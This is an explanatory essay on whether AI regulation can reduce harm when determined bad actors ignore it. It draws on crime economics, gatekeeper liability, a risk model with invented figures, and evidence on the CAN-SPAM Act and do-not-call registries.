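# What AI regulation can achieve when determined bad actors ignore it

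## How can a rule do good if the worst offenders ignore it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and official standards that govern how companies build AI systems and how people use them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. California and New York have passed laws that place transparency and safety duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. *Regulating AI Development*, a 2026 working paper by Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, counts about 370 AI-related measures that US state legislators introduced in 2026. The federal government has taken a lighter approach. An executive order of June 2026 invites frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators and rules out mandatory licensing.

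Critics of AI regulation often object that criminals and hostile states will ignore it, leaving honest developers to bear the whole burden. The strength of this objection depends on who causes the harm and whether anyone within the law's reach can stop them.

### The futility objection

Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, makes a strong version of this objection by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control can rely on inspectors to find enrichment plants and take stock of uranium, but he argues that AI development offers nothing similar to inspect. The chips are sold commercially, researchers publish their methods, and anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor, who needs no secret industrial complex.

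The next problem is self-interest. States keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice, but limiting AI would mean giving up military as well as economic power. Democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply. An international regime would therefore miss "the actors whose behavior is of greatest concern" and hold back their competitors. Koonin doubts that even domestic supervisors would have much power over AI companies. Bank examiners have leverage because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or release its models openly. In a newspaper article, *The White House Unblocks AI Development*, he identifies the actors he has in mind as state-sponsored programmes outside any Western framework and the worldwide community of open-source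 researchers.

Koonin directs these arguments at attempts to control which AI capabilities exist. He does not contest rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep records of their safety tests and incidents and let a government body inspect them. He also praises the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, because DNA synthesis is a real chokepoint, a step that few suppliers can provide and that is hard to replace.

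The economist Albert Hirschman called this style of argument the "futility thesis" in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of objections to reform. The thesis is that a reform will have no real effect on the problem. He also described the "perversity thesis", that the reform will make the problem worse, and the "jeopardy thesis", that it will endanger something valuable already gained. Koonin's paper contains all three, claiming that rules on development will not bind the worst actors (futility), will "produce outcomes contrary to their stated aims" (perversity), and will put American leadership at risk (jeopardy).

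The pattern is old. Legal scholar Justin Driver's *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* shows that respected critics of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 seldom attacked it directly and relied on the same three arguments. Cass Sunstein's *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds the futility thesis in the claims that background checks will not reduce gun violence and that one nation's emission cuts do no good. In *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Rebecca Coyne, who studied the history of spam policy, describes a "recurring myth of ungovernability" that opponents of regulation applied first to email and now apply to AI.

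None of this refutes Koonin, since a familiar argument can still be correct. Hirschman held that people make such claims far more often than the facts support, but he didn't think they were always false. Sunstein reviewed "nudges" (policies that steer people without forcing them) and reports that some had no measurable effect and a few backfired. He advises turning each claim into a hypothesis and testing it.

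The perversity claim is harder to test because it depends on how much a rule slows the firms that obey it and on what their rivals do meanwhile. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling its own AI oversight the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that the security problems of AI call for stronger rules. An article in Lawfare lists as a fallacy the idea that regulating at home amounts to unilateral disarmament towards China, but grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid and entrench the firms already in it. How much a rule slows firms will differ from one rule to the next.

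A rule can reduce harm even if it doesn't change what the worst offenders do. Their noncompliance makes the rule futile only if they cause nearly all of the harm and the rule also can't reach anyone whose help they rely on. Whether both conditions hold is a question of fact, and the answer varies with the harm.

### Who breaks a rule, and when it pays

People and firms respond to the same rule in different ways. A compliant actor follows a rule once it is clear, because it has a reputation, assets and customers to lose. An opportunist breaks a rule when it gains from doing so, and stops if punishment becomes likely enough. An outlaw breaks a rule regardless of what it requires, because it is hidden, abroad, backed by a state or already engaged in worse crimes. For example, Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* points out that licence terms mean nothing to nation-states,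 militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law.

Only some of the worrying actors on Koonin's list are outlaws. A hostile state's weapons programme is one under American law, but open-source researchers mostly are not. Many work under their own names for a university or a company, and they break no law by publishing a model where no law forbids it. Even those beyond the reach of American law have governments that could regulate them.

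The line between opportunists and everyone else comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, in his account, do not have unusual motives. They face different benefits and costs. In its simplest form the condition is that an offence pays if

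*g* > *p* × *f*

where *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of punishment and *f* what the punishment costs the offender. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm would gain $50,000 by breaking a rule that carries a $1 million fine. If the authorities punish one such breach in ten, the expected cost is $100,000 and the breach does not pay. If they punish one in a hundred, the expected cost drops to $10,000 and it does. (This version supposes that offenders keep their gains and are indifferent to risk. Becker worked with expected utility, which also allows for people who enjoy a gamble or dread one.)

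Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the number of offences depends more on the probability of conviction than on the severity of the sentence. He adds that none of the prominent theories of his day explained why. If outlaws have almost no chance of being convicted, multiplying the fine by ten adds little to the fine they can expect to pay.

Anonymity, lack of assets and foreign residence can all reduce the penalty an offender expects. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two ways a wrongdoer's liability can shrink. Anonymity lowers the probability of a penalty. If victims can identify one offender in a thousand, the expected value of every penalty is a thousandth of its face value. Lack of assets limits the amount an offender can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) defines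 the "judgment proof" as parties who cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe, and raising a fine beyond what they can pay takes nothing more from them. Foreign residence can reduce both the probability and the amount, because investigators struggle to gather evidence abroad and a court that rules against the offender may be unable to collect. For example, a swindler might have $5,000, a one in a thousand chance of being identified and, if identified, a one in ten chance of having to pay. The expected cost of a $1 million fine to him would be 50 cents.

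Prison is a threat even to people without money, but only where police can arrest them. A state-backed hacker's government will refuse to hand him over and may be paying his salary. An additional penalty for misusing software will do little to deter someone already planning mass murder.

In his essay, Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to catch offenders, and the answer is usually more than none. People who call an AI law futile because some will break it tend to overlook that this is true of every law worth having.

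When punishing offenders directly fails, a legislature can put a duty on someone else. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined the liability of private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He grouped it with other rules that enlist a wrongdoer's associates and market contacts as "de facto cops on the beat", such as those that hold accountants and lawyers responsible for their clients' frauds. A gatekeeper is a lawful business, such as a bank or a phone carrier, whose service outlaws need and which the law can require to refuse them. The swindler with $5,000 may be out of reach, but his bank has an address, a licence and a great deal to lose, so *p* and *f* are both large for the bank.

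*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) says that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would, and that this is difficult to show. A gatekeeper that fears punishment may also turn away honest customers who merely look odd. And refusing service does little to hinder outlaws who can get it from a supplier who doesn't ask questions or provide it for themselves.

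In AI, the developer can be a gatekeeper. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI systems that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law acts only against users, the police must pursue each case separately, while the company whose model made the frauds possible has little duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball is skeptical of central regulation, but he thinks acting at the developer level is often more effective than acting against users. He proposes private certifiers, which developers would join voluntarily in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. Few firms build frontier systems, which makes those firms "relatively legible to the law", but he warns that the ability to build such systems spreads quickly to smaller actors whom the state can hardly see. A developer also loses most of its power as a gatekeeper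 when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because users can then remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful requests.

### Harms that add up and harms that one actor can cause

A rule that changes only how compliant actors behave may do a lot of good or very little, depending on how the harm builds up, even if no gatekeeper can stop those who ignore it.

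Becker treated harm as a quantity that rises with the number of offences. This fits spam, unwanted calls and most fraud, where each incident adds its own damage, so halving the number of incidents roughly halves the harm. The benefit of a rule is then the share of the harm caused by people who will obey it. If firms that will comply send 60% of unwanted messages, the rule removes 60% of the nuisance, even if everyone else ignores it. If they send only 3%, critics are right that the rule is close to futile.

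Other harms need only one actor. A single engineered epidemic would be a catastrophe even if every other laboratory had behaved well. The same is true of a disaster from misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. This doesn't necessarily make regulation futile, because a rule can lower the odds of such a disaster even if some actors ignore it.

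In an invented example, ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. If a rule then leads nine of them to take precautions that cut their risk to 0.2% each, and the tenth ignores it, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 2.8%, a reduction of more than two thirds.

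The rule cuts the total risk by a smaller share if the developer who ignores it is also the most reckless. If the tenth developer carries a 10% risk, the rule lowers the total only from 17.8% to 11.6%.

| Tenth developer's yearly risk (invented) | Total yearly risk, no rule | Total yearly risk, nine comply | Risk over ten years, no rule | Risk over ten years, nine comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.8% | 63% | 24% |
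| 10% | 17.8% | 11.6% | 86% | 71% |

Over a single year, the rule removes nearly as much risk in the bad case (6.2 percentage points) as in the good one (6.8), because the reckless outlier mostly adds risk that the rule would not have reduced anyway. It would be a mistake to call the rule futile, and a worse one to call it sufficient. Over ten years, the outlier shrinks the benefit from 39 points to 15, because even if the other nine avoid a disaster, the tenth is increasingly likely to cause one. In that case the rule mostly delays disaster. Delay can still be worthwhile, and Koonin himself credits nuclear nonproliferation with slowing the spread of weapons without preventing it.

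Suppose that slowing the nine encourages the tenth to rush, as the perversity claim holds. In the example, the tenth's risk would have to rise from 1% to almost 8% before the total was back at 9.6%. That could happen, but anyone who says the rule will backfire is claiming an effect of about that size. The calculation also assumes that the ten risks are independent, which may be wrong. If the tenth developer copies safety methods that the nine had to invent, the rule does more good than the table shows. If it steals their most capable model, its risk depends on what they built.

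### What would show that a rule works

To test whether a rule reduces harm, researchers need a record of how much harm there was before it. They also need a comparison group of similar people or places that the rule did not cover, because harm rises and falls for other reasons. For example, spam might decline after a new law because filters improved that year. They must also measure harm as well as compliance, because compliance can rise while harm gets worse.

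Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people receive 100 unwanted messages a week, 40 from ordinary firms and 60 from outlaws. A new law leads the firms to stop sending 30 of theirs. The outlaws' share of the remaining messages rises from 60% to 86%. A newspaper could truthfully report that most unwanted messages now come from people who break the law, even though recipients get 30 fewer messages a week. The rise is a selection effect, meaning that the rate changed because the group being measured changed, while its remaining members behaved as before. This effect may have contributed to Coyne's figure that 97% of spam still broke the main US anti-spam law about a year after it passed.

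Good compliance figures can make a rule look more effective than it is. Every registered firm may file its paperwork while the harm shifts to another country, method or supplier. Researchers call this displacement, and a study that measures only the regulated activity will miss it.

Rare catastrophes are harder to learn from. In the invented example with ten equal developers, the chance of five years without a disaster is about 60% with no rule and 87% with one, so five quiet years would be weak evidence about whether the rule was working. Evidence has to come from things that happen more often, such as near misses, or from tests of whether developers' precautions hold up under attack. Spam is common enough, at about 160 billion emails a day by Coyne's estimate, that any effect of a change in the law would be detectable.

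## What did the CAN-SPAM Act change, and for whom?

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act) is the main US federal law on email spam. It took effect in January 2004, when many people feared that spam would make email unusable.

The CAN-SPAM Act allows companies to send unsolicited advertising by email to anyone who has not told them to stop. This is an opt-out rule, whereas an opt-in rule would require the sender to get consent first. A commercial email must have accurate sender information and a subject line that does not mislead. It must also be identifiable as an advertisement and include the sender's postal address and a working way to opt out. Senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act also forbids harvesting addresses from websites and sending mail through other people's computers without permission.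 It does not cover political spam.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer. The Department of Justice can prosecute the five crimes the Act created, and state attorneys general and internet service providers can bring civil suits. Ordinary recipients cannot sue. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) points out that a business whose employees' accounts fill up with spam cannot sue either.

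### Retailers and spammers

In 2005, FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers. They signed up for the retailers' offers with three new email accounts, watched the accounts for six weeks and then asked the retailers to stop emailing them. Every retailer that had sent them email offered a clear way to opt out, 89% honoured all three requests, and 93% honoured at least some.

MX Logic, a company that sold email filtering, checked unsolicited commercial email instead, testing a random sample of 10,000 messages against the Act each week of 2004. On average, 97% violated the Act that year, according to Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam*, and this is the figure Coyne cites. Compliance ranged from 0.54% in July to 7% in December.

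These results are compatible because they describe different populations. The FTC counted firms, and it chose large ones with brands to protect. MX Logic counted messages, so a spammer who sent a million counted a million times as much as one who sent a single message, and its sample excluded mail that customers had signed up for. Most of the retailers complied, while most of the mail in MX Logic's sample came from outlaws, or from opportunists who saw little risk of punishment. The FTC similarly distinguished legitimate marketers from "outlaw" spammers who ignore the law and go to great lengths to hide.

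Whether the Act caused the retailers' good behaviour is less clear. Nobody ran the same test on them before 2004, and a shop that wants its customers to return has its own reasons for letting them unsubscribe.

Magill's *FTC: Progress Being Made on Spam* (2005) quotes a before-and-after comparison by Lydia Parnes, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. She said that 66% of opt-out links in commercial email had not worked before the Act, whereas 89% of retailers now honoured opt-out requests. The 66% appears to be the wrong figure. In the FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003), it is the share of spam with signs of falsehood in the sender line, subject line or text. An earlier test put the failure rate for removal requests at 63%.

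Even with the corrected number, the two tests sampled senders too differently to be compared. For the earlier test, in 2002, the FTC and its partner agencies selected more than 200 emails that promised removal from a mailing list, all from spam that members of the public had forwarded to the FTC. The later test covered the country's leading online retailers, so the apparent fall in failures from 63% to 11% is almost no evidence of the Act's effect.

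### Why compliance fell

Compliance among spam messages got worse after the Act's first year. *CAN SPAM Act*, by the criminologist Alex Kigerl (2009), reviews the evidence, a 2007 study by Grimes. Grimes examined 1,133 messages from June 2004, chosen at random from about 4,800 that had reached five email accounts, and 801 messages from September and October 2006 that had reached two of the same accounts. Grimes left out blank messages, same-day duplicates, mail in other languages and obvious scams, then judged the rest as an ordinary user would.

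| Result in Grimes's samples | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line shows what is for sale | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| Message gives a postal address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Opt-out works | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| Opt-out is present but broken | 25.5% | 1.4% |
| No opt-out at all | 39.0% | 87.1% |
| Meets all three requirements (subject, address, working opt-out) | 14.3% | 5.7% |

The 2004 sample had 162 messages that met all three requirements, and the 2006 sample had 46. Online pharmacies, the largest category, sent one compliant message out of 179 in the first sample and none in the second.

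The exact levels deserve little weight. Grimes was stricter than the law about subject lines, since one that reads "out?" is uninformative but not necessarily misleading. Grimes was also more lenient than the law in not checking the technical sender information. The fall is harder to dismiss, because it comes from postal addresses and opt-outs, where compliance is fairly easy to judge.

Kigerl objects that about 1,100 messages may be too few for something as vast as spam, and that Grimes had no data from before the Act. The objection to the sample size is weak, because a random sample of that size estimates the 2004 compliance rate for those accounts to within about two percentage points, although five accounts may not resemble everyone else's. The lack of earlier data is a serious problem, because without it the study cannot show whether the Act made any difference.

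Opting out can lower the compliance rate because it removes lawful mail and leaves the illegal mail behind. Because of this selection effect, a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean the law is failing. Suppose 20 of every 100 spam messages a person receives comply with the Act, and 15 of those stop after the person opts out. Compliance drops from 20% to about 6% (5 messages in 85), even though the person gets 15% less spam.

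The fall in compliance could have happened without senders behaving any worse, but it could also have happened because illegal mail grew. If lawful messages had held steady at 14.3 for every 100 messages in 2004, illegal ones would have had to rise from about 86 to about 237 to bring compliance down to 5.7%. To distinguish the two explanations, Grimes would have needed to count the lawful messages reaching the same accounts in both years, but the published totals cover five accounts in 2004 and only two in 2006. The study may also have caused some of the selection. Grimes tested the opt-outs in the 2004 sample, and if that meant submitting the accounts' addresses, law-abiding senders would have dropped those accounts long before the second sample.

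The figures for broken opt-outs suggest that spammers were splitting into those who offered a working opt-out and those who offered none. In 2004, the opt-out did not work in about 42% of the spam messages that had one. By 2006, that share had fallen to about 11%. It is fairer to compare the FTC's 63% with these figures than with the retailer test, since they also measure spam. Fake opt-outs had become rare mostly because senders of illegal mail had stopped including them.

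### Before and after 2004

Kigerl's own study does have a baseline. He obtained 2,071,965 spam messages that a software website had collected between February 1998 and December 2008 using bait addresses, which are email accounts that exist only to attract spammers. He grouped the messages by month and ran an interrupted time series analysis, which models how a series normally moves from month to month and tests whether it jumped at a particular date, here January 2004. A computer program scored each message for compliance, for example by searching for "opt out" or "unsubscribe".

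He found no detectable jump in the volume of spam. The Act also made no clear difference to the share of messages that had opt-out wording, included a postal address or seemed to come from the United States. The only significant change was in subject lines. Before the Act, about 81% of messages had a subject line that shared a meaningful word with the body, and afterwards the share was about nine percentage points lower. However, that decline had begun in early 2002, and the program's classifications of subject lines often differed from a human checker's.

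Kigerl concluded that the Act had no influence on how much spam people sent, but his figures are too imprecise to show that. His central estimate is a drop of about 12% in January 2004, but spam varied so much from month to month that the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 69%. The study could easily have missed a cut of a fifth. It also tested for a sudden change on a single date, whereas a law might take effect gradually as the first cases reach court.

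Bait addresses also catch senders who harvest addresses from the web. The FTC, which used similar accounts in 2003, noted then that many marketers avoid this practice. A retailer that writes only to its own customers would seldom appear in Kigerl's data. His result is therefore evidence about senders who ignore the law, whom the Act did not visibly restrain. It does not show how other senders responded.

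Some spammers may have responded to the Act by moving abroad. Coyne reports that AOL, then one of the largest email providers, saw a 10% increase in spam from overseas. Kigerl found no such shift but considers his evidence inconclusive, because the address he used to locate a message often doesn't show where the spammer is.

### Trials, prison and fines

Kigerl later dropped the simple before-and-after comparison. In his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (2014), he examined whether spam varied with enforcement, which had changed a great deal over the years he studied. He assembled 5,490,905 messages from March 1998 to November 2013 and compared 17 monthly measures of spammers' behaviour with 11 measures of enforcement, public opinion and attention, while controlling for economic and technological trends.

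Enforcing the CAN-SPAM Act reduced spam to some extent. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) reports that months with more ongoing trials and more convictions were followed by months with less spam. Spam was also lower when spammers spent more total days in detention. Fines made no detectable difference. News articles about spammers in detention were associated with more spam, perhaps because most detentions were short and made the punishment look trivial.

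Kigerl suggests that fines failed because many spammers earned enough to pay them. It is just as plausible that fines failed because most spammers could not pay them. In December 2004 a federal judge in Iowa ordered three companies to pay an internet provider $1 billion for spamming. Few spammers could pay even a small part of such a sum, so most would have been judgment proof in Shavell's sense. Under either explanation, the threat of prison seems to have worked better than the threat of financial penalties.

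Several things other than deterrence could produce these correlations. Prosecutors do not bring cases at random. If police seize a spammer's computers shortly before a trial, or a court imprisons him, spam will drop even if no other spammer is deterred. Seventeen measures of behaviour and 11 of enforcement and attention also make 187 possible pairings, of which about nine would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Kigerl relied on news reports to measure enforcement, so cases that journalists ignored are missing.

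Even so, the pattern is roughly what Becker's account of crime would predict if some spammers were opportunists, which suggests that weak enforcement was part of the reason so many ignored the Act. Weak enforcement would not explain the behaviour of spammers beyond the reach of American courts.

### What filters did

Most of the evidence that spam became less of a problem after 2003 has another possible explanation, which is that filters improved. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report that the Act itself required, brings together several encouraging figures:

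- AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003.
- MX Logic found that spam made up 67% of the email passing through its systems in the first eight months of 2005, a decrease of 9% from a year earlier.
- In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of people who found spam annoying fell from 77% to 67% between early 2004 and early 2005.

According to the same report, internet providers had become much better at stopping spam. Some told the FTC that they now refused more than 80% of incoming email traffic at the moment of connection, because it came from known sources of spam, and then filtered the rest.

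Other providers worked on outgoing mail. Spammers were sending an estimated 60 to 80% of all spam through ordinary people's computers, which they had infected and could control remotely. Many of these computers acted as mail servers and sent messages straight to the internet, avoiding the checks that providers ran on their customers' mail. Providers responded by blocking port 25, the channel that mail servers use, for most home users. The spam then had to pass through the provider's own server, which could scan it and limit how many messages each customer sent. One provider that took both steps reported that the percentage of spam leaving its network through infected computers fell almost to zero.

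AOL's figure reflects only what got past its filters, so it cannot show that spammers sent less. Spam's share of all email before filtering is a better measure of that. MessageLabs, another email security company, found that this share was 63% in December 2003, just before the Act took effect. It rose to a peak in July 2004, then fell to 65% by July 2005, close to its level before the Act.

When a reporter asked Parnes how much of the progress was due to the law, she replied that separating its effect from that of technology was very difficult. The two can still be roughly separated, because a filter blocks messages on the way to the inbox without the sender's cooperation, while an opt-out prevents them from being sent only if the sender honours it. If a retailer stops writing to someone who has unsubscribed, the cause is the Act or the retailer's own policy. A drop in the number of advertisements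 from illegal pharmacies reaching the inbox is probably due mostly to the filter.

The law can also help filters work. If lawful senders identify themselves truthfully, filters can recognise their mail more easily and treat the rest with more suspicion. But this also gives spammers a reason to break the law, because those whose business depends on getting past filters would have to close if they complied. Grimes guessed that spammers ignored the Act because clear labels and honest subject lines would have helped filters catch them.

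### Success or failure by design

The FTC judged the Act effective because most legitimate marketers were following its rules and because it had given prosecutors and internet providers a new legal tool, which they had used in more than 50 cases. The agency was assessing a law that it enforced itself, although it hired two outside computer scientists for independent views. The number of cases measures enforcement effort but doesn't show how much spam was prevented. The claim about marketers is better supported. The FTC also acknowledged that spam was becoming more malicious, with more messages carrying software that could harm the recipient's computer, and that technology might be the most useful weapon against outlaw spammers.

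Coyne argues that the same law was bound to fail because of three choices Congress made. It chose an opt-out rule, which leaves recipients to refuse each sender separately when sending more mail costs almost nothing. It preempted, or overrode, most state law on commercial email when 36 states had their own anti-spam laws. And it gave the FTC the job of enforcing the law without any extra money or staff.

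Each choice mattered mainly for senders inclined to obey. An opt-in rule would have made all unsolicited advertising illegal, and Kigerl expects that legitimate marketers would have complied. But Kigerl's 2009 study concludes that a total ban would have changed little, because most spam was already breaking the law.

The state laws that Congress overrode were more ambitious than the federal one. Coyne counts 26 that let recipients sue, 22 that required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, and two, in California and Delaware, that banned unsolicited commercial email. Yet when FTC staff examined about 1,000 spam messages in 2003, only about 2% had the "ADV" label. That figure gives little reason to think the states had spammers under control, although it is not a true compliance rate, because each state's rule covered only mail to its own residents. Coyne objects that preemption ended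 the states' experiments before anyone could learn which of them worked, though she does not claim that the states would have found a complete solution.

Her argument about enforcement is stronger. The FTC brought roughly 20 cases under the Act in its first two years, against an industry that was sending billions of messages a day. If Kigerl's correlations reflect even a modest deterrent effect, more trials would have reduced spam.

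The FTC could do little to fix the Act's design. In 2017 it asked the public whether it should change its regulations under the Act, and it responded in *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019). Of the 92 comments it considered, at least 40 expressed concern or dissatisfaction about the opt-out approach. Some commenters asked for a right to sue, less preemption or a do-not-email list (an idea the FTC had rejected in 2004), and others wanted the FTC to work with payment companies to close spammers' accounts. The FTC replied that requiring opt-in, allowing private lawsuits or weakening preemption would exceed the powers Congress had given it. It left the regulations unchanged, including some clarifications from 2008, such as a ban on charging people a fee to opt out.

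The comments also contained a warning about compliant firms. The Online Trust Alliance, which audited retailers' email practices, found that the share of top retailers with good opt-out practices fell from 96% in 2015 to 88% in 2016. A one-year change may mean little, but it is a reminder that firms have to work to stay compliant.

### What private lawsuits add

Recent lawsuits in Washington State give some idea of what a right to sue would have achieved. The federal Act leaves room for state laws against deceptive email, and Washington's bans false or misleading subject lines. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled in a case against the clothing chain Old Navy that the ban covers false statements about how long a sale will last. *Washington Amends State Anti-Spam Law* (Mon, 2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits against retailers since the ruling. Plaintiffs can claim $500 for each email without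 proving that it harmed them.

The retailers have argued that the federal Act preempts the state law. Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026) reports that several courts rejected this argument. The National Law Review reported that a federal court rejected it again in May 2026, in a case against the shoe company Skechers. The argument still has some force. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act Against CAN-SPAM Preemption* distinguishes these cases from a 2009 appeals court decision on preemption, which dealt with misleading information about the sender's identity.

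Private plaintiffs have filed about five times as many cases in roughly a year as the FTC brought in the Act's first two years, but they are suing well-known shops over the wording of their sale promotions. A lawyer who hopes to collect damages has little reason to pursue an anonymous pill seller with no assets that a court can seize. Private lawsuits can make compliant firms more careful and may deter opportunists who have something to lose, but they have little effect on outlaws.

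### The parallel with AI preemption

Coyne thinks Congress risks repeating with AI the mistake it made with CAN-SPAM. Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor of that act, argued in 2003 that email crosses state borders and that a "patchwork" of state laws made no sense. Advertisers had complained that they could not keep track of the differences between state rules. Coyne finds the word "patchwork" again in arguments against state AI laws, including OpenAI's proposals to the White House and those of the US Chamber of Commerce. Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws failed. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which she says makes states' eligibility for federal broadband grants depend on repealing AI laws the administration considers too onerous.

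She accepts that uniform rules make compliance simpler and cheaper, but she suspects that companies start to favor them when state rules begin to cost them money. Her suspicion is reasonable, but we can't judge from the spam case how good a national AI law would be. The harm from preemption depends on how weak the federal rule is, and Congress could pair preemption with stronger duties than it imposed on advertisers.

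The CAN-SPAM Act preempted strict state laws with a mild federal one. This made little difference to spammers who obeyed neither, but it affected what the law required of ordinary businesses, which might otherwise have had to ask permission before sending their first advertisement. Preempting state laws has higher stakes in AI, because the companies most likely to comply include those that build the most capable systems.

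According to Coyne, activists and state legislators were arguing over several ways to govern email in the years before 2003, but the groups campaigning against spam dispersed once the federal law passed. Congress has not passed another major law on the subject since, and spam still makes up nearly half of all email.

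## Did do-not-call registries reduce unwanted calls?

The National Do Not Call Registry is a list of US phone numbers whose owners do not want telemarketing calls. The FTC opened it in June 2003, about six months before the CAN-SPAM Act became law. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2017), people added more than 10 million numbers in the first four days.

Before the federal registry, many states had do-not-call lists, but under federal rules people had to tell each company separately to stop making sales calls, as they still do with commercial email. The FTC had concluded that this was ineffective and put too much of the burden on consumers. The registry lets a person refuse most sales calls at once.

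### How the registry works

At least every 31 days, a seller must download the registry's numbers for the area codes it plans to call and remove them from its call list. The first five area codes are free. From October 2026, each additional one costs $85 a year, and the whole country costs $23,425 (Rijo 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

Charities, pollsters and political fundraisers can legally call numbers on the registry. A company can too if the person has bought something from it in the past 18 months, made an inquiry to it in the past three months, or given it written permission.

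The registry does not block calls, so it relies on the threat of legal action, including penalties from the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. In *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the first 15 months of enforcement. People filed about 675,000 complaints, which led to ten federal lawsuits and 99 FCC investigations. The FCC closed 54 of the investigations because the calls gave it no legal grounds to act. In some cases, the person complaining had not realised that the company could legally call its own customers. AT&T, one of whose units ran the registry for the FTC, paid $490,000 to settle investigations into its own sales calls.

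### The first surveys

Early surveys suggested that the registry had a large effect. In January 2004 the polling company Harris Interactive surveyed 3,378 adults online. Of those who had registered, 25% said they had received no telemarketing calls since, and another 67% said they had received fewer. That spring a consortium called Customer Care Alliance surveyed about 850 adults by telephone. Registrants recalled receiving about 30 calls a month before they signed up and 6 in the most recent month.

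That is an 80% reduction, which was also the FTC's target. The FTC had taken the target from Missouri, where officials used anecdotes to report a drop of 70 to 80% after the state set up its own list.

The GAO did not trust the 80% figure. Nobody had counted telemarketing calls before the registry opened, so there was no baseline. More than four in five of the registrants in the telephone survey had signed up over three months earlier, and the GAO thought it unlikely that they could remember how many calls they used to get in a month. Only 20% of the people approached took part, and the interviewers wrongly told them that the registry prohibited calls from charities. The Harris poll drew its respondents from a panel of internet users who had volunteered for surveys and may not have resembled other adults.

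The FTC replied that consumers, journalists and pollsters all reported the same thing, so it was reasonable to infer that the registry was working. About nine in ten registrants in two separate surveys reported fewer calls, which bad memory probably can't explain. But they all knew they had registered, and people who have just tried to stop something may be quick to notice an improvement. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that calls fell, but a poor guide to how much.

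### A blind trial in Britain

The UK communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office commissioned a much better test, a randomised trial of the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), the UK equivalent of the registry. According to Ipsos' *Research into the effectiveness of the Telephone Preference Service*, the researchers recruited people who were not on the list and asked them to keep a diary of every unwanted call to their home landline for four weeks in November 2013. They then registered half of them, without telling anyone which half, and asked everyone to keep a second diary in March 2014. Ipsos MORI's *Telephone preference service* (2014) reports the results for the 782 people who completed both diaries, 391 in each group.

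| Average calls per person in four weeks | November 2013 | March 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sales calls, registered group | 4.2 | 2.5 | −41% |
| Live sales calls, control group | 4.1 | 3.7 | −10% |
| All unwanted calls, registered group | 11.9 | 5.8 | −51% |
| All unwanted calls, control group | 11.9 | 10.0 | −16% |

After subtracting the fall in the control group, Ipsos MORI estimated that registration reduced live sales calls by 31% and all unwanted calls by 35%. In the second diary, 45% of the registered group recorded no live sales calls, compared with 26% of the control group.

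Calls to the control group also fell, even though it was not registered. Surveying only registered people about how their calls had changed, as the American surveys did, would have made the list seem responsible for the full 41% drop. Both groups received about the same number of market research calls in March. This supports the trial's results, because market researchers do not have to check the list and registration should not affect their calls.

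About three in ten people who kept the first diary did not complete the second, and younger people were more likely to drop out. This probably did not distort the comparison much, since equal numbers finished in each group, but the result may not apply to younger households or to mobile phones.

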